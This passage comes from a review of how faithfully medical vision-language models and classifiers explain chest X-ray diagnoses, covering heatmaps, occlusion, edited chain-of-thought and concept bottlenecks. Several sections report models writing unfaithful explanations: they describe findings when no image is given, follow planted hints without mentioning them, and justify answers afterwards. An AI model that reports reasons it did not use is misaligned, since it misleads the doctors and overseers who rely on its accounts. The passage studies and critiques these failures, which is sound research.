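Grad-CAM generally did best, but its average overlap was still 26.6% worse than the radiologists'. Its average hit rate, the share of cases in which the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the outline, was 29.4% worse. These figures come from a July 2022 preprint, released three months before the journal version. The gap was widest for small findings and irregular shapes. For lung lesions, overlap was 76% worse, probably in part because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse. For consolidation, where fluid or pus fills part of the lung, the heatmaps scored 56% better than the radiologists, perhaps because radiologists disagree about where a hazy patch ends.

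The strangest results are for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The classifier recognised them almost perfectly (AUROC 0.969), but the brightest point of the heatmap was on the device in only 36% of cases. Grad-CAM may blur thin tubes, or the network may recognise patients who have devices by some other feature of the image, in which case the heatmap may be right about what the network used. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a localisation score can't distinguish a model error from a heatmap error.

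The benchmark also tested heatmaps under favourable conditions. The team combined 30 networks for each heatmap and scored only cases in which the model had correctly detected the finding. The best single network had worse overlap than the combined networks for all ten findings. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, quotes the team's conclusion that heatmaps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

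### Swapping left and right

When a model takes both an image and text, researchers can also test its heatmaps by changing the text. *That's the Wrong Lung!* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2022) did this with GLoRIA, a network that takes an X-ray and a sentence from a radiology report. For each word, GLoRIA computes attention weights over a grid of image regions. Averaging these weights over the words in the sentence gives a heatmap that supposedly shows the place the sentence describes.

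The test images came from MIMIC-CXR. The ImaGenome dataset links sentences in the MIMIC-CXR reports to boxes around the parts of the chest they mention. GLoRIA's heatmaps had an AUROC of 0.69, meaning that a random pixel inside the box got more attention than a random pixel outside it 69% of the time.

McInerney and colleagues then swapped "left" and "right" in the sentences, so that a small right pleural effusion became a small left one. If the heatmap depended on these words, it would move to the other side of the chest, and its score against the original box would drop sharply. For sentences about only one lung, where the original AUROC was 0.65, the drop was negligible. Substituting a random sentence from the dataset also made almost no difference. The score fell clearly only when the team replaced the boxes with boxes from other patients' X-rays. GLoRIA apparently reached its score of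 0.69 by highlighting areas that matter on that X-ray, whatever the sentence was about.

If the patient has fluid only on the right, the swapped sentence is false, and a heatmap that stays on the fluid is sensible because there is nothing to highlight on the left. But this doesn't explain why random sentences, many of them about other parts of the chest, had so little effect.

A radiologist also rated 50 heatmaps from one to five, and GLoRIA averaged 1.7 for intuitiveness. This is a rough measure, since it relies on only one radiologist. The ratings improved most when the team retrained the model on MIMIC-CXR and let it put attention on a blank slot instead of the image. Many sentences in a report don't refer to any particular place, but attention weights must add up to 1, so without a blank slot all the weight has to go on the image. When the models were wrong, they often highlighted the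 corners and edges of the X-ray. McInerney and colleagues suspect that the models were using these areas as a substitute for the blank slot, since corners look much the same in every image.

### Covering one square at a time

Unlike GLoRIA, which matches sentences to images, a vision-language model answers questions, so a researcher can test its heatmaps directly by checking which parts of the image affect the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, ran this test on several such models. Three were versions of MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google: the original, one with a few layers fine-tuned, and one with all 34 layers fine-tuned. The fine-tuning was meant to keep the model's answer the same when someone rewords the question. The other models included LLaVA-RAD, built for radiology, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model.

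Each question was whether a finding was present. Most of the X-rays came from PadChest, a Spanish dataset with boxes drawn by radiologists. MIMIC-CXR supplied only 98 questions, and none of the heatmap results below come from it.

Sadanandan and Behzadan used occlusion on a 16 by 16 grid to find which regions affected the model's answer. They covered each square with grey in turn and recorded how much this reduced the model's margin in favour of its answer. The reductions form a causal map of the image, which they compared with the model's attention using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if both maps rank the squares in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

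| Model | Correlation of attention with causal importance | Attention inside the radiologist's box | Causal importance inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, a few layers tuned | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL (8 by 8 grid) | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

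Sadanandan and Behzadan stress that most of the correlations are negative. They are also very small. A correlation of −0.098 means the ranking by attention accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranking by causal importance. On VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese dataset, the correlations for the same three versions of MedGemma were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. The safest conclusion is that seeing where the attention fell would barely help a doctor work out which squares affected the answer.

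Other methods did no better. When the team used the size of each change and ignored its sign, integrated gradients had correlations between −0.21 and −0.28 for the three versions of MedGemma, and attention rollout had similar correlations. RISE, which averages the effects of many random masks, had a correlation of about 0.01.

The causal map also has faults. An enlarged heart covers many squares, and most of its outline stays visible when one of them is greyed out, so every square can look unimportant even though the model's answer depends on the heart as a whole. Errors like this could push a correlation towards zero, but they don't easily explain a consistently negative one, and filling the squares in other ways never made the correlation positive. Perhaps some of the attention goes to unimportant corners, as McInerney and colleagues saw in GLoRIA and its variants.

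### Using the image and highlighting the part used

A heatmap of attention is faithful only if the model uses the image and its attention falls on the parts it uses. LLaVA-RAD fails the first requirement, because it gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time. Its positive correlation was therefore measured against a causal map in which hardly any part of the image affects the answer. The MedGemma version with all layers tuned gave the same answer without the X-ray up to 77.9% of the time. Training it to answer reworded questions consistently seems to have partly taught it to answer from the question alone.

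MedGemma does use the image, but its attention is a poor guide to how. The original version had 14.8% of its causal importance inside the radiologist's box and only 8.7% of its attention there. It was relying on the diseased region more than the heatmap suggested. With Qwen3-VL the mismatch runs the other way. It had the largest share of attention inside the box of any model in the table, but only 3.1% of the causal importance was there. (Its maps were nearly uniform and its grid was coarser, so the 19.8% may reflect little more than the size of the boxes.)

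Sadanandan and Behzadan use causal importance inside the box to measure whether a model uses the image at all. This is questionable, because a model that relied entirely on a text marker in the corner would score zero even though it was using the image. Removing the image, as in the 99.1% result, is a much better test.

CheXagent, a chest X-ray specialist model, doesn't make its attention available, so it was tested by covering the whole box drawn by the radiologist and comparing the effect with that of covering a random area of the same size. On PadChest the difference was 0.038, with a confidence interval that included zero. On VinDr-CXR it was 0.568 when the areas were covered with grey and 0.692 when they were blurred. CheXagent therefore relied on the expected region in VinDr-CXR, but not measurably in PadChest. This test needs no heatmap and avoids the problem of findings that spread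 over many squares.

### Do classifiers really do better?

Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested two chest X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM. Their numbers don't fully support their claim that the classifiers pass the protocol that the vision-language models fail, and that the fault must therefore lie in those models' heatmaps rather than in the tests.

On 643 samples from CheXlocalize, one of the classifiers put 20.9% of its heatmap inside the radiologists' outline, compared with 21.4% for the best vision-language result. The brightest point fell inside the outline for 37.5% of that classifier's heatmaps and for 44–51% of the heatmaps made from MedGemma's gradient-weighted attention.

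When a control shuffled the pairing of heatmaps and outlines, about 15% still fell inside, compared with 21.4% for the correct pairs, so matching each heatmap to the right outline adds only about six or seven percentage points. The effect is small, but it means the paper's statement that overlap never beats the controls doesn't hold for CheXlocalize. The statement does hold for the boxes in PadChest, where the original MedGemma scored 0.037 on the true box and 0.052 on a random distant one.

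The more serious gap is that the paper reports no correlation between the classifiers' heatmaps and a causal map. If Grad-CAM on a classifier had reached a correlation such as 0.5, readers would know that the 256-square test can detect a faithful heatmap. In an insertion test, one classifier's heatmaps beat a random order by 0.024. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences for the vision-language models also ranged up to 0.024.

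So the evidence that these vision-language heatmaps are unfaithful is fairly good, while the evidence that classifier heatmaps are more faithful is thin.

### Questions with a verified region

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, approached the problem from the other end. They kept only questions for which an expert's box demonstrably matters to the model, and then checked whether heatmaps find the box. The X-rays came from ImaGenome (and so from MIMIC-CXR), VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR, a version of PadChest with findings located on the image. Every question had the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?", and the team filtered the questions separately for each model:

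1. They asked the question and kept it if the model answered correctly.
2. RadEdit, an image generator, repainted the inside of the expert's box so that the finding disappeared. They kept the question if the answer flipped.
3. RadEdit repainted everything outside the box instead, in two different ways. They kept the question if the answer stayed the same both times.

MedGround-Bench contains 3,940 samples from six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The model answers directly in 1,880 samples and reasons in writing before answering in the other 2,060.

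MedGemma-4B answered 58% of the ImaGenome questions correctly in direct mode, but only 20% of the questions passed all three steps of the filter. Gemma3-4B, a general model, answered 85% correctly, and only 3% of the questions passed. This is probably because all the questions seem to concern findings that are present, so a model that always says "yes" answers every question correctly at step 1. But failing the filter doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut. Doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged by its width relative to the chest, so repainting the area around the heart could reasonably change the answer.

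Each surviving box has been shown to affect the answer, so overlap with these boxes is closer to a measure of faithfulness than overlap in CheXlocalize is.

### Why marking everything scores well

Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing methods on these samples. They turned each heatmap $H$ into one or more rectangles and compared these with the expert's box $B$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap B|}{|H \cup B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|H \cap B|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|H \cap B|}{|B|}$$

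Intersection over union (IoU) is the usual localisation score. The table gives percentages for direct answers, averaged over the six models, and includes MedFocus, the team's own method.

| Method | IoU, ImaGenome | Precision, ImaGenome | IoU, VinDr-CXR | Precision, VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 39.3 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 44.8 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 60.3 | 13.6 | 22.1 |
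| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 46.4 | 9.4 | 15.1 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 12.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 64.7 | 14.9 | 16.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention has the highest IoU of the existing methods on ImaGenome, and its recall is 99.9%. If $H$ contains all of $B$, the intersection is $B$ and the union is $H$, so IoU and precision both equal $|B|/|H|$. The method's IoU and precision are almost identical on every dataset, which means that it marks nearly the whole X-ray. Its IoU of 39.2% on ImaGenome is roughly the share of the picture that the experts' boxes cover. The conversion to rectangles may partly explain this, because a thin diagonal streak becomes a rectangle that covers most of the chest.

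Marking the whole image is therefore a useful baseline, and none of the existing methods beats it on ImaGenome or PadChest-GR. Xiong and colleagues also tuned the brightness threshold of three methods on 144 separate questions. This raised the average IoU over all samples from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion, mostly by making them mark more of the image. Gradient-weighted attention, which marks almost everything, averages about 26.3% on the same samples.

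Occlusion does better on precision than on IoU. A patch placed at random would have a precision of roughly 39% on ImaGenome and 8% on VinDr-CXR, because those are the shares of the image inside the boxes. Occlusion reaches 60% and 22%, so its heatmaps contain information about where the evidence is. Its IoU is low partly because ImaGenome's boxes often cover an entire lung. If the model used only a small part of that lung, even a perfectly faithful heatmap would have a low IoU. Attention rollout has a precision of 13% and 1.6%, worse than a random patch, which is consistent with the negative correlations that Sadanandan and Behzadan found for it.

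### MedFocus and its home advantage

MedFocus gives up on pixels and works with 11 named regions, such as the left lung, the heart and the collarbones. It starts from a normal X-ray on which these regions are already marked and uses optimal transport, a method for matching one distribution to another at the lowest cost, to find the same regions on the patient's X-ray. Another network then tidies the borders. MedFocus blacks out a rectangle around each region in turn and measures how much less probable the model's original answer $y$ becomes:

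$$\Delta_c = \sum_t \max\big(0,\; \log p(y_t \mid x) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{x}_c)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the X-ray, $\tilde{x}_c$ is the X-ray without region $c$, and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer. The question and the earlier tokens stay the same. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.30 without the left lung and to 0.85 without the heart. The scores are 1.10 and 0.06, so MedFocus reports the left lung. It also tests four pairs of regions, such as both lungs together. If no region lowers the probability by more than a quarter, it marks the whole image.

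This is occlusion with larger and more sensible pieces, which avoids the problem of a finding spreading over many squares. MedFocus has an IoU of 54.3% on ImaGenome, 33.0% on PadChest-GR and 14.9% on VinDr-CXR.

MedFocus takes its 11 regions and its normal X-rays from ImaGenome, which very likely helps it on that dataset. McInerney and colleagues point out that ImaGenome's boxes surround parts of the anatomy rather than the disease itself. The correct answer is therefore often a rectangle around a region already on MedFocus's list, and a method that outlines a small patch of disease can't match it. In VinDr-CXR, radiologists drew boxes around the findings. MedFocus cannot mark anything smaller than its regions, and for a nodule it tends to highlight a whole lung.

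But box size explains much of the difference between MedFocus's scores of 54.3% on ImaGenome and 14.9% on VinDr-CXR. Marking the whole X-ray scores 39.2% and 7.7% on the same datasets, so MedFocus scores 1.4 times the baseline on ImaGenome and 1.9 times on VinDr-CXR. Any rectangle half the size of the X-ray that still contains the finding would double the baseline. On VinDr-CXR, MedFocus scores only slightly higher than ordinary occlusion, which has higher precision.

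Comparing MedFocus with a rule that always marks both lungs, without running the model, would settle the matter, but Xiong and colleagues don't report this comparison. The boxes include part of the lungs in 767 of the 804 ImaGenome samples, and MedFocus selects each lung in about three quarters of them, so the rule might do very well. MedFocus has a smaller lead over occlusion for the 35 samples whose boxes include the heart (45.4% against 39.1%) than for the lungs (55.3% against 24.0%).

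There is some evidence that the regions MedFocus selects affect the model's answer. Blacking them out reduced the probability of the original answer to 0.22 on average, compared with 0.57 for areas of the same size elsewhere. MedFocus picks whichever region causes the largest drop, so its regions were bound to cause a larger drop than others, but selection alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

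### What a clinician may infer

Suppose a vision-language model diagnoses the 74-year-old woman from the earlier example with pneumonia, and its heatmap covers her right lung. The lungs fill much of any chest X-ray, so a heatmap can easily cover one regardless of what the model used. The model may have used the white patch, a marker in the corner, or nothing in the image. On current evidence, her doctor should not treat the heatmap as a reason to trust the diagnosis. A Grad-CAM heatmap from a classifier may deserve slightly more weight, but the tests so far don't establish that.

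A heatmap that highlights an odd area, such as a pacemaker, is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove a fault, since MedGemma relied on the diseased region more than its attention suggested.

Her doctor would learn more from three extra runs of the model: one without the X-ray, one with the white patch covered, and one with an equally large area covered elsewhere. If the model still predicts pneumonia without the X-ray, the heatmap is irrelevant. If covering the patch changes the prediction but covering the other area doesn't, the model probably used the patch. A hospital could build these runs into its software, and they would take far less computation than a map of 256 squares.

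Neither MedGround-Bench nor CheXlocalize can show whether a heatmap would help a doctor recognise that the model is wrong, which is when doctors most need help. MedGround-Bench contains only correct answers, because nobody can say in advance which region a wrong answer should depend on, and CheXlocalize scored only findings that the classifier had detected.

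## Do written explanations give the model's actual reasons?

A vision-language model can explain its answer in sentences, which a doctor can check more easily than a heatmap. The text it writes before the answer is called its chain of thought. Whether this text describes how the model reached the answer depends partly on how the model learned to write it.

### How a model learns to write like a radiologist

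*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes NV-Reason-CXR-3B, a small vision-language model from NVIDIA. Radiologists first recorded themselves thinking aloud as they read 100 X-rays. These recordings were far too few to train on, so the team had a language model rewrite about 100,000 MIMIC-CXR reports in the same style. They then trained NV-Reason-CXR-3B to produce the rewritten text from the X-ray.

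The rewriting model was given the report but not the image. In one published example, the original report has five sentences about a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), a chest tube, some fluid and an enlarged heart. The rewritten version adds that the windpipe is open, the ribs are normal and there is no free air under the diaphragm, none of which is in the original. The prompt had asked for comments on what was absent as well as what was present. A model trained on such text can learn to put a sentence about normal ribs near the end, whether or not the image supports it.

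The second stage of training is reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 responses to each X-ray, and software scores each one:

$$r = r_{\text{findings}} \times r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{length}}$$

The first term compares the findings listed in the answer with labels taken from the hospital's report. It is the number of findings in both lists divided by the number in either. The format term is 1 if markers correctly separate the reasoning from the answer and 0 otherwise. The last term penalizes responses under 400 tokens. For example, if the labels are fluid and an enlarged heart, and the model lists fluid and pneumonia, the findings score is 1/3. If the response has 300 tokens, a penalty of 0.25 lowers the score to 0.08. Training then makes every token of the above-average responses more likely.

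The score doesn't depend on what the reasoning says, so a response with the right list and a false sentence about the ribs gets the same score as one in which every sentence is true. Myronenko and colleagues also found that without the length penalty, the model quickly learned to cut its reasoning short once the list was correct, which suggests that it didn't need much of the text to produce the list.

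The paper calls the explanations faithful, but its evaluations cover only the accuracy of the list and the opinions of two radiologists on ten cases. In one error it reports, the model diagnosed a pneumothorax that wasn't there. When someone asked for the evidence, the model cited a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. Myronenko and colleagues present this as a benefit of transparency, and the drain may well have caused the error. But the model gave that reason only after the diagnosis, when asked, and a drain would be plausible evidence to cite whatever the cause. Erasing the drain from the image and rerunning the model would have been a better test.

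### Correct, based on the image, or used for the answer

Suppose a model writes that the 74-year-old woman from the earlier example has a white patch in her lower right lung, and then answers that she has pneumonia. A radiologist can check whether the sentence about the patch is correct. To learn whether the model based that sentence on the X-ray, a researcher has to change the image and see whether the sentence changes. The researcher can test whether the answer depends on the sentence by editing the sentence, keeping the image the same, and seeing whether the answer changes.

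These tests can give any combination of results. For example, if the question mentions a cough and a fever, the model could write, without using the X-ray, that there is a white patch, and then base its answer on that sentence. If the patch happens to be there, the sentence is correct and determines the answer, but the model did not find the patch on the X-ray.

None of the faithfulness tests below used MIMIC, so their percentages are not estimates for models that read MIMIC records. The data come from VQA-RAD (questions about radiology images), CheXpert Plus (an expanded version of CheXpert), medical exam questions and a dementia study. A MIMIC patient may have an X-ray, a report on that X-ray and days of measurements, so a model can take its answer from more sources and has more ways to name the wrong one in its explanation. The list of possible failures and the methods for finding them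 still apply to MIMIC.

### Editing the model's own reasoning

Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested whether answers depend on the text. Their method, CoT-Mediate, has four steps:

1. The model looks at an image, writes its reasoning and answers a question.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, changes one clinical detail in the reasoning and states the answer that the new version implies. If the model wrote that the heart "appears to be enlarged", the edit might make it normal, which implies "no" to a question about enlargement.
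3. The researchers keep the items where the implied answer differs from the model's answer with the original reasoning.
4. They give the model the edited text with the same image and check whether it now gives the implied answer.

They either presented the edited text as evidence in the prompt or inserted it where the model's own reasoning would be, so that the model only had to continue with an answer. LLaVA-Med, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, followed the edit in 33.3% of eligible items when it appeared as evidence and 73.5% when it appeared as the model's own text. For MedGemma-4B, the figures were 55.9% and 61.6%. Whether a model seems to rely on its reasoning can therefore depend on how the edited text is supplied.

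The controls below show how often the answer changed at all. LLaVA-Med's answer changed slightly more often than it followed the edit, mainly because some questions had no yes-or-no answer.

| Text the model received | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence: reworded, same facts | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| As evidence: edited | 36.3% | 55.9% |
| As evidence: edited, no instruction to rely on it | 38.0% | 46.9% |
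| As evidence: edited, image replaced by plain grey | 38.7% | 68.3% |
| As its own text: reworded, same facts | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| As its own text: edited | 76.2% | 61.6% |

Rewording hardly changes the answers, so most of the changes must come from the clinical content of the edits. The third row shows the effect of removing the standard prompt's instruction to base the answer only on the evidence. Removing it made no clear difference to LLaVA-Med but lowered MedGemma's rate by 9 points, so about a sixth of MedGemma's changes in the evidence condition were due to obeying that instruction.

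Telling a model that it wrote a text is also different from putting the text in the model's reasoning. LLaVA-Med followed the edited text 16.0% of the time when the prompt introduced it as "Your own earlier finding", compared with 34.3% under the neutral label "Evidence". MedGemma followed the text about as often under either label.

Bhowal and Mahanta conclude that both models use their stated reasoning for a majority of eligible items, but this is true only in a narrow sense. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averages 11 words and may do little more than restate the answer. In 285 of its 479 eligible items, the edit changed whether the reasoning described something as present or absent. If the reasoning says there is no fluid, "no" is the only consistent answer to "Is there fluid?". LLaVA-Med followed 86% of edits to presence or absence but only 17% of edits to left or right, while MedGemma followed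 74% and 47%. The figures for left and right come from only 29 and 38 items, but they give doctors reason to be wary of relying on the text to learn which lung is affected.

A model can also change its answer to follow edited reasoning even if it didn't need the original reasoning to reach that answer. When the researchers asked for an answer from the image without any reasoning text, LLaVA-Med gave the same answer as with its original reasoning in 89.5% of eligible items, and MedGemma did so in 82.0%.

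A model can follow the text without using the image. When a grey rectangle replaced the scan, both models changed their answers to match the text more often, MedGemma by 12 points. A model that invented its reasoning and then answered accordingly would get a perfect score on CoT-Mediate. In the full method, a second model checks whether the image supports the reasoning, but Bhowal and Mahanta left this step out of their study.

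Another weakness is that no medical expert checked the edits or the answers they were supposed to imply. The software also tried to reject edits that shared 75% or more of their distinct words with the original. Changing only "enlarged" to "normal" in "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image" leaves 8 of 10 distinct words in common, so the rule would reject a good edit and favour a larger one.

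### Is the text based on the X-ray?

In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing or damaging the image. They collected 103,592 spoken interpretations of chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, who moved a cursor over the regions they were discussing. They then trained two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, CheXthought-CoT on the text alone and CheXthought-VLM on the text and cursor positions. They compared both with the original Qwen3-VL and with MedGemma 1.5 on 300 CheXpert Plus X-rays kept out of training.

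| Test | CheXthought-VLM | CheXthought-CoT | Qwen3-VL-8B | MedGemma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a finding with no image | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Still reports a finding after its region is blacked out | 4% | 6% | 19.6% | 47.4% |
| Recognises that a blurred image is poor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Recognises that a low-resolution image is poor | 90% | 30% | 62% | 12% |

In the first test, the models were asked to interpret "this CXR" (chest X-ray) without being given one. Every model described abnormalities every time, so fluent, specific text isn't evidence that a model received an image. A model that fails this test may still use an image when it has one. CheXthought-VLM also failed every time, but it almost always stopped reporting a finding when the relevant region was blacked out.

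The blackout test is closer to what a doctor would want to know, but its results are rough. MedGemma's rates for single findings include 71.4%, 57.1% and 14.3%, which are five, four and one sevenths, so each may be based on as few as seven X-rays. The results also don't include how often each model reported the finding before the blackout, and a model that rarely reports disease beforehand will rarely report it afterward either. On other datasets, Qwen3-VL found the disease in only 4.3% of abnormal X-rays.

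A black mask is also a poor choice for a pneumothorax, which itself looks dark. MedGemma still reported a pneumothorax in 75% of masked cases and Qwen3-VL in 41.6%, and the black rectangle may have caused some of these answers. The rectangle can't explain why Qwen3-VL still reported fluid in 75% of cases, since fluid looks white.

The image-quality test checks what the text says about image quality against a known change to the image. MedGemma usually interpreted blurred X-rays without noting any problem with the image. The CheXthought models did much better on blur, but radiologists often comment on image quality, and a model trained on their words might do so regardless of the image. To rule this out, readers would need to know how often the models also report problems in good images.

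Sharma and colleagues also gave two models a series of X-rays from one patient and asked how the disease had changed. CheXthought-VLM described the change correctly in 95% of cases when the X-rays were in their true order and 87% when the order was reversed. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 59% to 24%, as would happen if it often described the usual course of a disease without comparing the images.

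Radiologists' ratings don't reveal these problems. Three radiologists scored explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing the source, and MedGemma 1.5 averaged 4.13, about the same as GPT 5.2 (4.14) and above Claude Opus 4.5 (3.89). The radiologists' own explanations averaged 4.81. A further test of correctness did use MIMIC-CXR, with 300 images. CheXthought-CoT scored 4.73 for "causal support", which measures whether the stated observations support the conclusion, but its findings matched the dataset's labels for only 40.3% of the images. Some of the labels may be wrong, but a model can still give a well-argued explanation for a wrong answer.

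### Do the cited facts affect the answer?

In the text-only study *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 questions from MedQA, which is modelled on the US medical licensing exam. Each model chose an answer and named the key clinical concepts behind it. When the team removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again, the answer changed for only 23.3% of the cited concepts.

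The other 76.7% may still have played a part, because the question may contain other evidence for the same conclusion, as with the repeated "effusion" in the occlusion example. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge this. Evidence can also seem to have played a part when it didn't, because the models sometimes give different answers to the same question. The middle column below is calculated from ten runs of each question.

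| Model | Different answer to the same question | Different answer after removing a cited concept |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 8% | 33% |
| GLM-4.7 | 17% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 23% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% |

If the removal runs varied randomly as much as the repeated runs did, the concepts OpenBioLLM cited had almost no measurable effect, even though its score is among the highest. The concepts MedGemma cited had a clear effect.

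The same problem affects the study's claim that explanations are less faithful when the answer is correct. Removing a cited concept changed 21% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, and almost any edit can change an uncertain answer. Removing concepts the model had not cited would have shown whether the cited ones affected the answer more.

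Even the worked example is hard to interpret. The question describes a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. The concepts the model cited include DiGeorge syndrome and a hormone deficiency that the syndrome causes. Both are conclusions that don't appear in the case description, so it isn't clear what the software removed.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used commercial models and found that their written reasoning steps often had no effect on the answer. When the study added hints to the questions, the models readily adopted the suggested answers without mentioning the hints. The order of the answer options, another possible hidden influence, made little difference. In a hospital record, the hint could be a colleague's tentative diagnosis in an earlier note. Editing the reasoning, as in CoT-Mediate, would not detect the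 influence of an unmentioned hint, because it tests only the stated reasons.

### When a language model describes another model's attributions

In some systems, one model makes the prediction, a method such as Shapley values scores its inputs, and a language model turns the scores into a paragraph. The paragraph can be wrong about the first model's reasons because the scores may misrepresent that model or the text may misrepresent the scores.

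The earlier part of Kamalov's dementia study found that attributions gave credit to tests the patient never had. Kamalov then had four language models write 51,200 short reports for doctors from the attribution tables. The models were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three open Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The prompts ranged from a bare table of scores to a fixed template, where software checked the claims and sent them back for correction.

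With the bare table, the open models mentioned that a test was missing in 48% of cases. Naming the missing tests in the prompt raised this to 88% and cut the share of claims that cited a missing test as evidence from 2.1% to 0.1%. But it encouraged a new error. When no test was missing, 3.0% of the open models' reports wrongly described one as missing. This never happened with the template, which had a field for missing tests that the model could fill with "none".

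Changing the prompt did not eliminate errors about direction, such as whether a patient's memory score raised or lowered the risk. Under every type of prompt, between 12% and 14% of the open models' direction claims contradicted the scores. With the template, the rate was 26% for the smallest model and 8% for the largest. With the bare table, more than half of the open models' reports contained at least one such error. The automatic checker missed most of these errors, so Kamalov used Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 to measure them. These judges found almost no errors in Sonnet's reports. That may be right, but Sonnet and both judges come from the same company, and the 50 reports that a physician reviewed to validate the judging were all by Qwen models.

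Errors in the attributions also carried over into the written explanations. If the share of attribution on missing tests rose from none to all, the odds that an explanation cited a missing test as evidence would double. A more realistic rise of ten percentage points would increase the odds by about 7%.

Doctors would probably find it most useful to know whether ordering a missing test would change the prediction. Kamalov counted a prediction as changed if the predicted probability moved by at least 0.10. With the template and the checker, statements about this were correct 69% of the time for the open models and 99.9% for Sonnet. However, across all prompts, the missing test changed the prediction in only 26% of the open models' cases and 17% of Sonnet's. A program that always wrote "this test would not change the prediction" would have been right about 83% of the time for Sonnet and 74%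 for the open models, which is better than the open models did even after correction.

Sonnet's 99.9% isn't achievable in a clinic either. The checker could determine whether a test would change the prediction because Kamalov had hidden a result that already existed. For a patient who never had the test, software could only estimate the effect by trying a range of plausible results. It is much easier to state correctly whether an input raised or lowered the predicted risk. A program can read the sign of each score and fill in a fixed sentence, such as "the oxygen level raised the predicted risk", without using a language model.

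## Can predictions be explained by named clinical findings?

A program can report that the oxygen level raised the predicted risk because "oxygen level" is already the name of a column in the hospital's records. Pixels and the numbers inside a network have no such names. Designers can supply names in advance by building the model around a list of clinical findings, or they can train an ordinary model and then search its internal activity for parts that can be named.

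### Findings first, then the diagnosis

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two steps. A network gives each finding on a fixed list, such as fluid or an enlarged heart, a score between 0 and 1. A second model then predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone:

$$\hat c_k = g_k(x) \;\; \text{for } k = 1, \dots, m, \qquad p = h(\hat c_1, \dots, \hat c_m)$$

Here $x$ is the X-ray, $g_k$ detects finding $k$, and $h$ turns the $m$ scores into a probability. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reported that such models were about as accurate as standard ones on the tasks it tested, and that correcting their mistakes about findings made their final predictions substantially more accurate.

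Suppose $h$ is a logistic regression for pneumonia with the invented score

$$s = -2 + 3\,\hat c_{\text{patch}} + \hat c_{\text{fluid}} - 1.5\,\hat c_{\text{heart}}$$

An enlarged heart counts against pneumonia because it suggests heart failure instead. For the 74-year-old woman, the network gives 0.8 for a white patch, 0.2 for fluid and 0.6 for an enlarged heart, so $s$ is −0.3 and the probability of pneumonia is 0.43. Her radiologist knows that a heart looks wider when the patient is lying down, decides that hers is normal, and changes the 0.6 to 0. This raises $s$ to 0.6 and the probability to 0.65.

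Nobody can correct a heatmap in this way. MedFocus's regions also have names, but "left lung" is a place, not a finding.

A model that predicts only from a list of findings loses any information that isn't on the list. Some designers therefore add a side channel that carries the raw input directly to the final step. According to *Concept Bottleneck Models*, a user then can't change one finding in isolation, because the final step still receives the original image.

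### When a score carries more than its name

Even without a side channel, the scores themselves can carry extra information, which is called leakage. Leakage depends partly on how the two steps are trained. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes two options. In independent training, the final model learns from the true findings. In joint training, it learns from the network's scores, and training also adjusts the network to reduce errors in the diagnosis.

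Suppose a jointly trained network gives a score of 0.9 for an enlarged heart when the X-ray has a "lying down" marker and 0.7 when it doesn't. If both hearts are enlarged, both scores are correctly above 0.5, but the final model can use the difference to infer whether the marker is present. A radiologist who changes either score to 1 removes that information, so a correct edit can make the diagnosis worse, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns.

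*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as a score carrying more information about the diagnosis than the true finding does:

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A score can also leak information about a different finding.

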